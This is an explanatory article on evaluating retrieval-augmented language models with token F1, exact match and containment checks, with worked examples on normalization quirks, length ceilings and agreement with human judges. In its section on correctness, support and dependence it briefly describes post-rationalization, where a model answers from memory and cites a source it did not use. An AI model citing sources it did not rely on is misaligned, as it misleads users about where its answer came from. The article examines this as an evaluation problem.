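# Scoring answers from retrieval-augmented language models: token F1, containment in the retrieved evidence, and the limits of each

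## The question, the scratchpad, the answer and the reference

A retrieval-augmented language model searches a collection of text before it answers a question, and writes its answer with the results in its input. The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. A language model stores many facts from training in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Lewis and colleagues called this store parametric memory, and wrote that it is hard to revise or extend and gives little insight into where an answer came from. A searchable collection of documents eases both problems, because an operator can replace a document and a reader can open it.

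People who run retrieval-augmented language models want to know whether an answer is right and whether it is based on the retrieved text. Reading the answers one by one is slow, so most evaluations rely on automatic scores. Two of the easiest to compute are token F1 and containment. Token F1 measures how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the dataset's reference answer. Containment checks whether one string occurs inside another, such as "1995" in the retrieved text. Both only compare strings, so they are at best indirect evidence of whether an answer is true or where the model got it.

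### From question to score

For example, the dataset pairs the question "In what year did Michael Jordan return to the NBA?" with the reference answer "1995". Jordan, the basketball player, left the Chicago Bulls in 1993 and came back on March 19, 1995 (Sports Illustrated, *This Day in Sports History*, 2020). Some datasets list several accepted answers for each question.

The system first searches a collection of passages. In the 2020 design, a component called the retriever turns the question and every passage into vectors, and picks the passages whose vectors have the largest inner product with the question's. The collection was Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages of 100 words each, and during training the retriever returned the top five or ten. The passages returned by a search are called the retrieved set.

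The retrieved set is often too long to use whole, because a model accepts only so much input and operators may set a tighter limit. The common method is to add passages in order of relevance until the limit is reached and drop the rest. The scratchpad is the text that remains, and it is the only retrieved text the model receives when it answers. Papers usually call it the context, and *Recall Is Not Enough* (Bala, 2026) calls it the packed context to distinguish it from the retrieved set. The two are easy to confuse in a results table because the usual search score, the share of relevant documents found, is measured on the retrieved set before any passages are dropped.

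The model now gets a prompt. A typical one, from *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023), has an instruction to answer from the passages, then each passage under its title, then the question, then the word "Answer:". The model's answer is called the output, in this case "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995." A scoring program lowercases the output and the reference, strips punctuation and articles, and compares them. The output is often much longer than the reference because current models tend to reply in sentences, while references in Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries, average a little over two words. Those references are short because annotators agree on short answers more easily.

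Many newer systems search repeatedly. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that may run dozens of searches for one question. At each turn the model requests a search, requests more text around something it has already found, or gives its final answer. The surrounding software then appends the turn and its results to the scratchpad. Each search in this system ranks 300 candidate passages, keeps at most ten and shows the model one snippet from each, roughly a tenth of the passage. A search therefore adds at most about one passage's worth of retrieved text to the scratchpad.

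Other agent systems summarize the history as they go or replace older search results with placeholders, so the scratchpad can lose text as well as gain it. An evaluator therefore has to save the scratchpad as it was when the model answered. The context also contains the agent's own reasoning and search queries, which are not part of the scratchpad. If the model guessed "1995" in a query, a string search over the whole context would count that guess as evidence.

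Cutting does the most damage to multi-hop questions, whose answers need facts from two or more documents. HotpotQA, a dataset of such questions, includes one about the theater where the composer and lyricist of the musical *Big Fish* is a residential artist. One document identifies the composer as Andrew Lippa, and another connects Lippa with the Ars Nova Theater. A packer that ranks passages one at a time can keep two near-copies of one document and drop the other. Without the document on Lippa, the scratchpad lacks the answer string. If the packer drops the document on *Big Fish* instead, a string search still finds "Ars Nova Theater", but nothing in the scratchpad links the theater to the musical.

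### Correctness, support and dependence

Suppose the search for Jordan's return could have ended with either of two scratchpads.

- **Scratchpad A:** "Michael Jordan came back to the Chicago Bulls in March 1995."
- **Scratchpad B:** "Michael Jordan left the Chicago Bulls in October 1993 and turned to minor league baseball. The Houston Rockets won the NBA title in 1995."

Both contain "1995", and the output is the same sentence in both cases. Only A gives a reader grounds for believing it.

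An output is *correct* if the part that answers the question is true and adequate. Any additional information does not affect this judgment. For example, a model that names Ottawa as the capital of Canada and adds a population figure has answered correctly, regardless of where the figure came from.

An output has *support* if the scratchpad states or implies it. Anything the model adds to the answer, such as the population figure, needs support as much as the answer does. A supported output can still be false, because the model may be repeating an error from a retrieved page.

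An output *depends* on the scratchpad if the scratchpad caused the model to give it and the model would not have given it otherwise. A model that has the year of Jordan's return in its parametric memory may write "1995" whatever the search finds. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, warn that a system can give its user the right answer and cite a source it did not use.

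The three properties can occur in nearly every combination. In the cases below, "A with a misprint" is scratchpad A with "1994" in place of "1995", and the second column shows what the model would have answered without a scratchpad.

| Scratchpad | Answer without it | Output | Correct | Supported | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "I don't know" | 1995 | yes | yes | yes |
| A | 1995 | 1995 | yes | yes | no |
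| B | 1995 | 1995 | yes | no | no |
| B | "I don't know" | 1995 | yes | no | yes |
| A with a misprint | 1995 | 1994 | no | yes | yes |
| A with a misprint | 1994 | 1994 | no | yes | no |
| B | 1995 | 1993 | no | no | yes |

A model that took the year from scratchpad A and a model that could have given it without the scratchpad leave identical questions, scratchpads and outputs, so comparing those texts can't distinguish them. An evaluator has to ask again with the passage removed or altered and see whether the output changes. The model that could not answer on its own and copied "1995" because it appeared beside the Rockets presents a different problem, since it did use the scratchpad but got the right year by luck.

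Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give a parallel to scratchpad B. A model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites two documents, one that gives Berlin as the capital and one that only praises its nightlife. The model may have drawn the answer from its training and then looked for documents containing the word "Berlin", which they call post-rationalization. It may have found even the right document this way.

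Papers define "faithfulness" differently, so two systems with the same "faithfulness" score may have passed different tests. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement (support) and causally affected it (dependence). *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* requires only support, meaning that the provided text states or implies the response.

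### Three checks under one name

"The answer is contained" is similarly ambiguous because it doesn't specify whether the answer is the dataset's or the model's, or what contains it.

The *reference-in-output check* tests whether the reference string appears in the model's output, and evaluators use it as a sign of correctness. If the reference is "1995", the output "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" passes. *TAGGRAPH* (2026) calls this check containment, *KORE* (2025) calls it cover exact match, and other papers call it "contains" or "strict recall". The check doesn't use the scratchpad, so a model that never searched can pass.

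The *reference-in-scratchpad check* looks for the reference string in the retrieved text given to the model and ignores the model's output. It is meant to indicate whether support for the right answer was available, so a model can pass it and still give the wrong answer, "1993". Bala calls this check answer-in-context. *An Analysis of Decoding Methods for LLM-based Agents* (2025) uses a similar measure, Answer Support Recall, which is the share of questions for which the correct answer appears in at least one document the agent retrieved. This measure covers all the retrieved documents, so it would still count text that was later removed.

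In the *output-in-scratchpad check*, an evaluator looks for the model's own answer in the scratchpad as a sign of support. People sometimes also read a match as a sign of dependence, which it cannot show. The check doesn't use the reference, so it also works on questions that have none. Models rephrase, so the whole output rarely appears in the scratchpad. The sentence about Jordan's return, for example, occurs word for word in neither scratchpad. Evaluators therefore look for a short answer within the output, or count the share of its words that occur in the scratchpad. The output has seven words, not counting "the". Scratchpad A contains five of them and scratchpad B contains six, because B happens to include "NBA", so B scores higher even though it does not support the answer.

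Papers often report "containment" without saying which string must contain the other. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026), for example, introduces "a containment metric, computed offline from stored responses", and says it was added because some references begin with a preposition that correct responses omit. Checking whether the output contains the reference would not fix this, since "1995" does not contain "in 1995". The metric would have to check whether the reference contains the output. *Not One Belief* (2026) explicitly accepts a match in either direction between the answer and any accepted reference. This rule is lenient enough that "March" would pass when the reference is "March 1995".

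Readers of a containment figure should find out which string the program looked for and in which text. In the Jordan example, "1995" appears in the output and in both scratchpads, A and B, and the model's short answer also appears in both scratchpads. Every check that looks for the year gives the same result for A and B, although only A supports the answer.

### False positives and false negatives

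A metric gives a false positive when it marks an output as having a property that the output lacks, and a false negative when it marks an output as lacking a property that the output has. Both terms are clear only when the property is named. When the reference-in-output check passes the Jordan sentence beside scratchpad B, the result is a true positive for correctness, but a false positive if read as a sign of support.

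Some wrong answers also pass as correct, most clearly when a model mentions the reference only to reject it. *Not One Belief* gives the example "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper", which passes if the reference is Edward Hopper. An answer that Jordan came back "in 1996, not 1995" would pass in the same way.

Exact match makes the opposite error. It gives 1 only when the output and reference are identical after the clean-up of case, punctuation and articles. The Jordan sentence is right but gets 0, a false negative, because the full sentence and "1995" are different strings.

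Sometimes the fault lies in the reference. Jordan retired again and came back a second time in 2001, with the Washington Wizards, as the Associated Press' *Jordan tries to recapture magic as Wizard* reported that September. The question could refer to either return. "2001" is a defensible answer and "1995, and again in 2001" is a better one, but the dataset lists only "1995". A plain "2001" will be marked wrong against that reference, however carefully the strings are matched. Someone has to notice the second comeback and either add it to the accepted answers or reword the question.

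Once a person has judged the outputs, the false positives and false negatives of a yes-or-no check are easy to count. With a graded score such as token F1, the evaluator must first pick a cut-off to decide whether an output that scores, say, 0.4 passes, and the number of each type of error changes with that cut-off.

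## Computing token F1 against a reference answer

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, set out the usual way to compute token F1. The dataset has over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and each answer is a stretch of text from the paragraph. Two people answering the same question often choose slightly different stretches, such as "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". Exact match treats these as different answers, while token F1 gives credit for the words they share.

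### The procedure

1. Take the final answer out of the output and leave any reasoning behind.
2. Normalize the answer and the reference: convert them to lowercase, delete punctuation, remove the articles "a", "an" and "the", and reduce every run of spaces to one.
3. Split both strings at the spaces. The resulting words are the tokens. (Language models read and write a different kind of token, which is often only part of a word.)
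4. Count the tokens that the two strings share. If a word occurs three times in one string and twice in the other, it adds two to the count.
5. Compute precision, recall and F1 from the count.
6. If the dataset accepts several answers, score the output against each and keep the highest F1.
7. Average over all questions, giving each the same weight.

For an output of n tokens and a reference of r tokens that share m tokens, the formulas are:

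- precision = m / n
- recall = m / r
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2m / (n + r)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. The short form on the right, which *Connecting the Dots* (2026) also gives, is easier to compute by hand. If the strings share no tokens, F1 is 0.

Normalization turns the response "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995." into "michael jordan returned to nba in 1995", which has seven tokens. The reference answer, "1995", has one token, which is also in the response. Precision is 1/7, recall is 1, and F1 is 2/8, or 0.25. The response is correct and would have scored 1 without the six extra words.

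Systems built for SQuAD returned only a stretch of text, so evaluators could score the whole output. Current models often reason before they answer, so an evaluator has to find where the answer starts. *BOS Summary* (2026) scores the text after "Answer:" and cuts anything the model writes for the next turn of the conversation. *Rank4Gen* (2026) uses the last "Answer:" in the output, which matters if the model writes the word more than once. *PiCA* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) has the model put its answer between tags, and also uses F1 as part of a training reward. If extraction fails and leaves 192 words of reasoning in front of the Jordan sentence, its F1 falls from 0.25 to 0.01.

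During normalization, the *Official evaluation script for v1.1 of the SQuAD dataset* deletes punctuation without putting a space in its place, so "1993-1995" becomes the single token "19931995" and shares no token with "1995". Similarly, "3.5" becomes "35", so an output of "35" gets full marks against the reference "3.5". The script removes only ASCII punctuation. It leaves curly quotation marks in place, so an output of “1995” with those marks scores 0 against the reference "1995".

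Removing articles can delete part of the answer. In *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a benchmark of clinical nutrition questions in Indonesian, it removed the "A" from "vitamin A", and 67 of the 911 references contain a standalone "a". Exact match then cannot distinguish "vitamin" from "vitamin A". The effect on F1 is small when the reference is long, but "vitamin" scored against "vitamin A" gets 1 instead of 0.67. If the reference is the blood type "A", both the reference and a correct output become empty strings. The v1.1 script then finds no shared tokens and gives an F1 of 0, although exact match gives 1 because the two strings are identical.

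The v1.1 script scores a question without an output as 0 and includes it in the average. If a system crashes on 20 of 100 questions and averages 0.50 on the other 80, its average F1 is 0.40. An evaluator who drops the 20 crashed questions would report 0.50.

### Exact match and token recall

Exact match uses the same normalization and also takes the best score over the accepted answers. An output that passes exact match also has an F1 of 1, except in cases like the blood type. However, an output can have an F1 of 1 and still fail exact match, because token F1 ignores word order. For example, "Lippa, Andrew" gets an F1 of 1 against "Andrew Lippa" but an exact match of 0.

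The average F1 is therefore normally at least as high as the average exact match, and the gap shows how much partial credit the outputs received. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored people on the SQuAD test set, exact match was 77.0% and F1 was 86.8%. Most of the mismatches came from phrases that one person included and another left out. For example, "monsoon trough" has two tokens and "movement of the monsoon trough" has four after "the" is dropped. They share two tokens, so the F1 is 0.67.

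Token recall is the recall term on its own, m / r. *H2HMem* (2026), a benchmark of agent memory, defines it as the proportion of reference tokens that appear in the answer. The Jordan sentence has a token recall of 1 because extra words don't lower the score. An output that lists every year from 1990 to 2000 also has a token recall of 1, though its F1 is 0.17.

Token recall resembles the reference-in-output check, but it gives partial credit and does not require the words to appear together. The output "Andrew Smith and Maria Lippa" has a token recall of 1 against the reference "Andrew Lippa" but fails the reference-in-output check.

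### The length ceiling

Suppose the output contains every token of the reference. Then m equals r, and the formula becomes

F1 = 2r / (n + r)

The score now depends only on the two lengths. When the output is at least as long as the reference (n ≥ r), the formula gives the highest possible F1, because the output can't share more tokens with the reference than the reference has.

If an answer of n tokens contains all r tokens of the reference, its F1 is 2r/(n + r). F1 therefore reaches 0.5 only if n is at most 3r, and 0.8 only if n is at most 1.5r.

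| Reference length | Ceiling for a 7-token output | 20 tokens | 50 tokens | Longest output that can reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 3 tokens |
| 2 tokens | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 6 tokens |
| 5 tokens | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 15 tokens |

Reference answers in Natural Questions are so short that a correct answer in an ordinary sentence usually has a token F1 below 0.5. If the reference is "1995" and the cut-off is 0.5, "In March 1995" just passes, but "It was in 1995" fails.

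The prompt can therefore affect the score more than the model does. Suppose that all references are one word long and wrong answers score 0. A system that answers in seven-word sentences and is right 90% of the time averages 0.225, while one that gives bare answers and is right 60% of the time averages 0.60. If adding "answer in as few words as possible" to the first system's prompt makes it give bare answers without getting more questions wrong, its average rises to 0.90.

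Two systems' F1 scores are hard to compare unless both systems had the same instructions about the form of the answer. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral*, kept the prompt and the scoring rule fixed while comparing 8 to 20 models on each dataset. Even with the same prompt, some models may write more than others, so reporting the average output length beside F1 is useful.

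### Choices that change the score

Many papers cite SQuAD for their F1 but compute a slightly different metric. For each of six choices, the table shows one output's score under two rules.

| Choice | Reference | Output | F1 under each rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated words | New York | New York, New York | 0.67 if repeats count, 1.00 if they don't |
| Punctuation | john and andy | john , andy | 0.80 if deleted, 0.67 if the comma is a token |
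| Several accepted answers | 1995; March 1995; March 19, 1995 | 1995 | 1.00 for the maximum, 0.72 for the average |
| Date formats | Jan 5, 2018 | 2018-01-05 | 0 as written, 1.00 after conversion |
| Yes/no questions | yes | Yes, both are American | 0.40 by overlap, 0 if all-or-nothing |
| Chinese text | 北京 (Beijing) | 北京市 (Beijing City) | 0 by words, 0.80 by characters |

The SQuAD script and *LitSeg* (2026) count repeated words, whereas *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026) counts each distinct token once in each string. In a long output, most repeats are words like "in" and "of" that don't occur in a short reference. Counting them once lowers the output's token count and raises its F1. F1 can fall instead if the repeated words are the ones that match. The intersection sign in a paper's formula can mean either rule, so it doesn't show which one the paper used.

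*LitSeg* strips case and punctuation but keeps articles, which gives the Jordan sentence eight tokens and an F1 of 0.22. *XDomainBench* (2026) removes stopwords (very common words such as "to" and "in"), which leaves five tokens and an F1 of 0.33. The same answer scores 0.22, 0.25 or 0.33, depending on which common words the program removes.

The example with the comma comes from *MATA* (2026), which cites the SQuAD v1.1 definition but splits the text without first deleting punctuation. The official SQuAD script would have deleted the comma.

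**Several accepted answers.** Under the maximum rule, adding an accepted answer can raise a score but never lower it. Panthi and Abdelfattah apply this rule to TriviaQA, a trivia dataset that lists alternative names for its answers. *M³Exam* (2026) compares each output with a single canonical answer, so an output that uses another valid name can score 0. *Rank4Gen* averages over the accepted answers, so an output that matches one of them perfectly loses credit for not matching the others, and a more complete list lowers its score.

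The number of references also affects comparisons between models and people. Each question in the SQuAD test set has at least three human answers. Rajpurkar and colleagues measured human performance by scoring the second answer against the others, so people had one fewer reference than models. *MeeQA* (2023), a dataset of questions from meeting transcripts, corrects for this by leaving out each human answer in turn, scoring models against the rest, and averaging the results.

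**Numbers and dates.** Token F1 gives no credit for the same number in a different notation. In *Quasar* (2017), human testers lost points for answering "0" when the reference was "zero". An evaluator can add "0" to the accepted answers or convert both strings to a common format before scoring. *QUIETT* (2026) converts dates and changes Roman numerals to Arabic ones, so that "III" matches "3". *XDomainBench* compares the numbers first and sets both F1 and token recall to 1 if they match.

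**Yes/no questions.** If the reference is "no", the output "Yes, there is no doubt" shares a token with it and gets an F1 of 0.33, despite meaning the opposite. HotpotQA's scoring script, *hotpot_evaluate_v1.py*, prevents this. If either the output or the reference is just "yes", "no" or "noanswer" after normalization, the output gets 0 unless the two are identical. The rule also gives 0 to correct answers that include an explanation, such as "Yes, both are American" when the reference is "yes". PyTerrier, a software library for search experiments, combines this rule with SQuAD's normalization and the maximum over accepted answers, and applies the rule to any dataset the user scores.

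**Unanswerable questions.** Some datasets include questions that the text does not answer, to test whether a model will abstain. The *Official evaluation script for SQuAD version 2.0* uses an empty string as the reference for these questions. An empty output gets 1 and anything else gets 0, including "The passage does not say". To credit such a reply, an evaluator has to convert it to an empty string during extraction. *M³Exam* also gives 1 when both strings are empty, but *SpeakerMem-R1* gives 0 if either string is empty.

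Annotators can disagree about whether a question has an answer. If the score were simply the maximum over references, a model would get full marks for abstaining whenever even one annotator had abstained. *BOS Summary* follows the majority rule used by QuAC, a dataset of questions asked in conversation. If at least half of the references are "CANNOTANSWER", the model must abstain to get credit. Otherwise the program removes those references and scores the output against the rest.

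A model that abstains on every question gets an average F1 equal to the share of unanswerable questions, which is 0.20 if one in five is unanswerable, so the SQuAD 2.0 script also reports separate averages for answerable and unanswerable questions.

Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, so splitting at spaces usually turns a whole answer into one token and F1 into exact match. *Rank4Gen* counts shared characters instead when the reference is in Chinese. This restores partial credit, but it also gives credit to wrong answers that happen to share characters with the reference. For example, 东京 (Tokyo) scores 0.50 against 北京 (Beijing) because both contain 京. If normalization removes only ASCII punctuation, a Chinese full stop after 北京 counts as a third character and lowers the score from 1 to 0.80. Character F1 and word F1 are on different scales, so a lower average in English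 than in Chinese does not show that the model is worse in English.

### Other scores called F1

F1 is a general formula for comparing the items a system returned with the items it should have returned. The items can be words, whole answers, pages or sentences, and papers often call all of these scores "F1".

In *Grounding Agent Memory in Contextual Intent*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compute F1 over sets of answers. This suits questions with several answers, such as which restaurants a traveler is still considering. If the reference is New York and Boston and the output is New York and Chicago, one of the two answers is right, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.50. Token F1 over the bare names would be 0.67, because "New York" counts as two words and "Boston" as one.

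*M³Exam* uses a set-based F1 as a diagnostic for questions whose answers are image identifiers. All the identifiers begin with "img", so if the program counts that prefix as a token, "img 12" gets 0.50 against "img 47" even though they are different images.

Other F1 scores measure an agent's citations instead of its answer. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) tests agents on collections of PDF files and reports Page F1, which compares the pages an agent cites with the smallest set of pages that human annotators found sufficient. It also reports Doc F1, which makes the same comparison for whole documents. An agent that cites the right document but the wrong page gets a Doc F1 of 1 and a Page F1 of 0. The benchmark measures answer correctness separately with an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade the answers.

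*Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports an F1 that is partly a containment check. Its program returns 1 if the reference string appears anywhere in the output. Otherwise, it computes token overlap, and if there is none, it compares characters. The Jordan sentence scores 1 under this rule and 0.25 under SQuAD's. Length no longer limits the score of outputs that contain the reference, so the results are not comparable with ordinary token F1. The string match also ignores word boundaries, so the output "1995" would score 1 against the reference "5".

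HotpotQA's script reports three F1 scores. The first is token F1 on the answer. The second, supporting-fact F1, compares the sentences the system cited as evidence with those the annotators marked. For the third, joint F1, the script multiplies the two precisions to get a joint precision and the two recalls to get a joint recall, then takes the harmonic mean of the two. If a system gives the bare answer "1995" and cites one of the two required sentences and nothing else, its joint precision is 1, its joint recall is 0.50 and its joint F1 is 0.67. If it cites the same sentence but answers with the seven-word Jordan sentence, its joint precision falls to 1/7 and its joint F1 to 0.22.

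## Where token F1 misjudges correctness

Token F1 compares an output with one reference wording of the answer, or at best a few, so it can give a low score to a correct output that uses different words and a high score to a wrong output that shares most of the reference's words. How often these errors occur depends on the systems and the questions. Researchers measure their frequency by having people judge the same outputs.

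### Correct answers with low scores

The best-known measurements concern models that are now obsolete. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) collected answers to 301 questions from Natural Questions from 12 systems. Ten retrieved passages and gave short answers. The other two were set-ups of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, which answered without retrieving passages. One set-up received only the question, and the other also saw 64 sample questions with their reference answers.

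Two of the researchers judged all 1,490 distinct answers without knowing which system had written them. They could use a search engine, and a third person decided the 202 cases where they disagreed. The table shows five of the 12 systems.

| System | Average F1 | Correct according to people |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, question only | 27.5 | 71.4% |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 50.5 | 75.8% |
| DPR | 52.3 | 58.8% |
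| R2-D2 | 61.4 | 71.4% |
| EMDR² | 62.6 | 73.1% |

Without examples, InstructGPT had the same accuracy as R2-D2, but its F1 was 34 points lower. The 64 examples raised its F1 by 23 points and its accuracy by 4.4 points, so they mostly taught the model to answer in the dataset's style. Even with them, its F1 was below that of DPR, a retrieval system whose accuracy was 17 points lower.

Kamalloo and colleagues compared the rankings with Kendall's tau. This is the number of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs (with an adjustment for ties). Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The ranking by F1 had a tau of 0.37 with the ranking from human judgments, and the ranking by exact match had a tau of 0.23.

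InstructGPT's F1 is low in large part because its answers are long. The Jordan sentence is one of Kamalloo and colleagues' examples of answers that contain the reference inside an explanation. Such answers made up only 10.1% of the 493 correct answers that failed exact match, since most of the systems gave short answers. The other mismatches had different causes, many of which also lower F1. The pairs below come from the paper, with F1 calculated under SQuAD's rules.

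| Cause | Two answers to the same question | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Forms of a name | Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar / B. R. Ambedkar | 0.33 |
| Older names of Beijing | Peking / Jicheng | 0 |
| Hyphen | s-block / s block | 0 |
| Precision of a date | 1960 / July 4, 1960 | 0.50 |
| Precision of a place | Camping World Stadium / Orlando, Florida | 0 |
| Two-part question | between 1881 and 1885 / Started in 1881 and finished in 1885 | 0.55 |
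| Error in the reference | K'iche / Mestizos | 0 |

In the last pair, the question asks for the largest ethnic group in Mexico, and the reference "K'iche" is wrong. Ambiguous questions and wrong references together accounted for about 14% of the exact-match failures. Another 20.6% came from questions for which the dataset listed only some of the many possible answers. Asking the model to be brief doesn't help with any of these problems.

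*Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* covers systems closer to current ones, in which a general-purpose model reads retrieved passages and answers in its own words. Four models (Flan-T5, Alpaca, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2) answered 100 questions from each of three datasets: Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TopiOCQA, which contains questions asked in conversation. The researchers chose questions for which the search had found the right passage, so that wrong answers came from the model and not the search. Two graduate students judged each response, and a third judgment settled any disagreement. The judges accepted 961 of the 1,200 responses.

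The accepted responses had an average F1 of 0.45 and a median of 0.33. Exact match gave 1 to 22% of them.

The paper gives two incompatible accounts of how often F1 accepted correct responses. It first reports that 39% of them passed, with a score of 0.5 or more. It later reports a false negative rate of 39%, which would mean that 61% passed. The median score for correct responses was 0.33, so at least half of them scored below 0.5. Only the first account fits that median, so the false negative rate is about 61%.

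Nearly half of the correct responses (448 of 961) had an F1 of 0.3 or less. The researchers attributed 60.8% of these low scores to responses that were more elaborate than the reference. Asked about the composer of *Big Fish*, Alpaca named him, repeated that he was a residential artist, and said that the Ars Nova Theater is in New York City. The response contains all three words of the reference, but it has 20 tokens after normalization, so its F1 is 0.26.

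The next largest group, at 10.8%, was open-ended questions. Asked what the Watergate scandal was, Flan-T5 described a political scandal that involved Nixon's administration and led to his resignation. The reference answer describes secret and often illegal activities by members of that administration. Both are fair answers, but they share only the words "was", "of", "Nixon" and "administration", so the F1 is 0.21.

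### Wrong answers with high scores

The opposite error, a high score for a wrong answer, was much rarer in the same sample. Only 3.8% of the 239 wrong responses reached an F1 of 0.5. The average F1 across all 239 was 0.10 and the median was 0, so at least half shared no word with the reference. The risk is greater for dates, quantities, full names and whole statements, because a wrong answer may differ from the right one by a single word.

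*Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares F1 with an LLM judge's verdicts on 1,176 questions and answers from agents that search the web. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for systems that store and retrieve past conversations. Both papers give examples of F1's errors but don't count them. The first three rows below come from Wan and colleagues and the rest from Jiang and colleagues.

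| Reference | Wrong output | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June 1943 | June 3, 1943 | 0.67 |
| June 16, 1911 | June 16, 1909 | 0.67 |
| Lauren McGraw Wagner | Laurel McGraw Wagner | 0.67 |
| three items | five items | 0.50 |
| John completed the project | Sarah completed the project | 0.75 |
| compatible with Mac | not compatible with Mac | 0.86 |

The first row is a composer's date of birth. The output has the wrong day but the right month and year, so two of its three tokens match and its F1 is 0.67. The Jordan sentence, which is correct, gets 0.25. Any cut-off low enough to accept the Jordan sentence also accepts the wrong date of birth.

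Token F1 gives every word the same weight, regardless of how much it affects whether the answer is correct. If the output and the reference both have r tokens and differ in one of them, F1 is (r − 1)/r. If the output is the reference with "not" added, F1 is 2r/(2r + 1). Both values approach 1 as the reference gets longer. With a ten-token reference, one wrong word gives an F1 of 0.90, and an added "not" gives 0.95. Mistakes of this kind therefore score higher on datasets with longer reference answers, even though those datasets penalize correct answers in full sentences less.

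Jiang and colleagues also list correct answers that score 0, including "inexpensive" against the reference "cheap" and "2 PM" against "14:00". Yet F1 gives a direct contradiction in their examples 0.86.

Some of the errors in Wan and colleagues' list depend on how the program handles punctuation. The correct answer to one question was the even integers, written 2ℤ. The agent wrongly answered ℤ₂, the integers modulo 2, and got an F1 of 1.00. In another case, "56,000" got 0 against "56000". Both scores would make sense if the program replaced punctuation with spaces, which splits the formulas into the same three tokens and the number into "56" and "000". SQuAD's script, which removes punctuation without adding spaces, would give 0 to the wrong formula and 1 to the right number.

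Partial credit for wrong answers can make up much of an average F1. In *ENGRAM*, Patel and Patel (2025) tested six memory systems on LoCoMo, a dataset of questions about long conversations, and reported both F1 and the share of answers that an LLM judge accepted. On questions about time, LangMem had an average F1 of 38.3, but the judge accepted only 24.2% of its answers. Even if every accepted answer had an F1 of 100, those answers would contribute only 24.2 points to the average. At least 14 points must therefore come from rejected answers, whose average F1 was at least about 19. Some of those answers may have been correct, since LLM judges make mistakes, but wrong answers about dates are also especially likely to share words with the right ones.

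### Token recall and the reference-in-output check

The usual fix is to use token recall or to check whether the output contains the reference answer. Neither score falls when the model adds an explanation, so Alpaca's answer about the theater passes both.

*Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* compared these scores with the human judgments of the 1,200 responses. The last column gives Spearman's rank correlation between each score and the judgments. It is 0 when the two are unrelated and rises as correct responses tend to score above wrong ones.

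| Score | Average on correct responses | Average on wrong responses | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Token F1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Reference-in-output check | not reported | not reported | 0.53 |
| Token recall | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.67 |

Token recall came closer to the human judgments than any other word-matching score, and closer than two methods that use a trained model to compare meanings. The stricter reference-in-output check did less well, probably because it requires the output to contain the reference word for word. If the reference is "March 1995", the output "March 19, 1995" has a token recall of 1 but fails the check.

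The correlations make F1 look somewhat worse than it is. People gave each response one of two labels, and 80% of the responses got the same label. With labels split this way, a finely graded score without ties can't exceed a correlation of about 0.69, even if it ranks every correct response above every wrong one, while a yes-or-no score can reach 1. F1 has some ties, so its maximum is higher than 0.69, but comparing 0.47 with 0.53 is still unfair. The averages are easier to interpret. Average recall is 0.62 higher for correct responses than for wrong ones, and average F1 is 0.35 higher.

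The choice of score also reversed the ranking of systems. The paper compared the four models with FiD, an older system that was trained separately on each dataset and had learned to answer in the style of the references. The results on Natural Questions were as follows.

| System | Token F1 | Token recall |
|---|---|---|
| FiD | 53.9 | 54.5 |
| Flan-T5 | 50.6 | 54.0 |
| Alpaca | 19.5 | 48.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.2 | 58.0 |
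| Llama-2 | 9.8 | 59.3 |

Llama-2 is last by F1 and first by recall. GPT-3.5 has a higher recall than FiD on all three datasets. These results don't prove that the newer models were right more often, because the annotators judged none of FiD's answers and a long answer has more chances to include a reference word by accident. Length could explain part of Llama-2's five-point lead over FiD. Kamalloo and colleagues' human judgments do support the general pattern, since InstructGPT was also last by F1 but level with the best retrieval systems when people judged its answers.

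Another advantage of the reference-in-output check is that it depends less on the prompt. In *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall*, Yuan, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested 31 models without retrieval on 2,000 factual questions. They added the check, which they called "Contains", after noticing that some models gave wordy answers that failed exact match but weren't wrong. The table shows three of the models, first with only the question and then with one worked example in the prompt. Vicuna-33B is LLaMA-33B with additional training to follow instructions.

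| Model | Exact match, no example | Exact match, one example | Contains, no example | Contains, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B | 27.3 | 45.3 | 46.6 | 46.7 |
| Vicuna-33B | 34.3 | 41.4 | 44.2 | 44.8 |
| MPT-7B | 3.5 | 28.9 | 30.4 | 29.9 |

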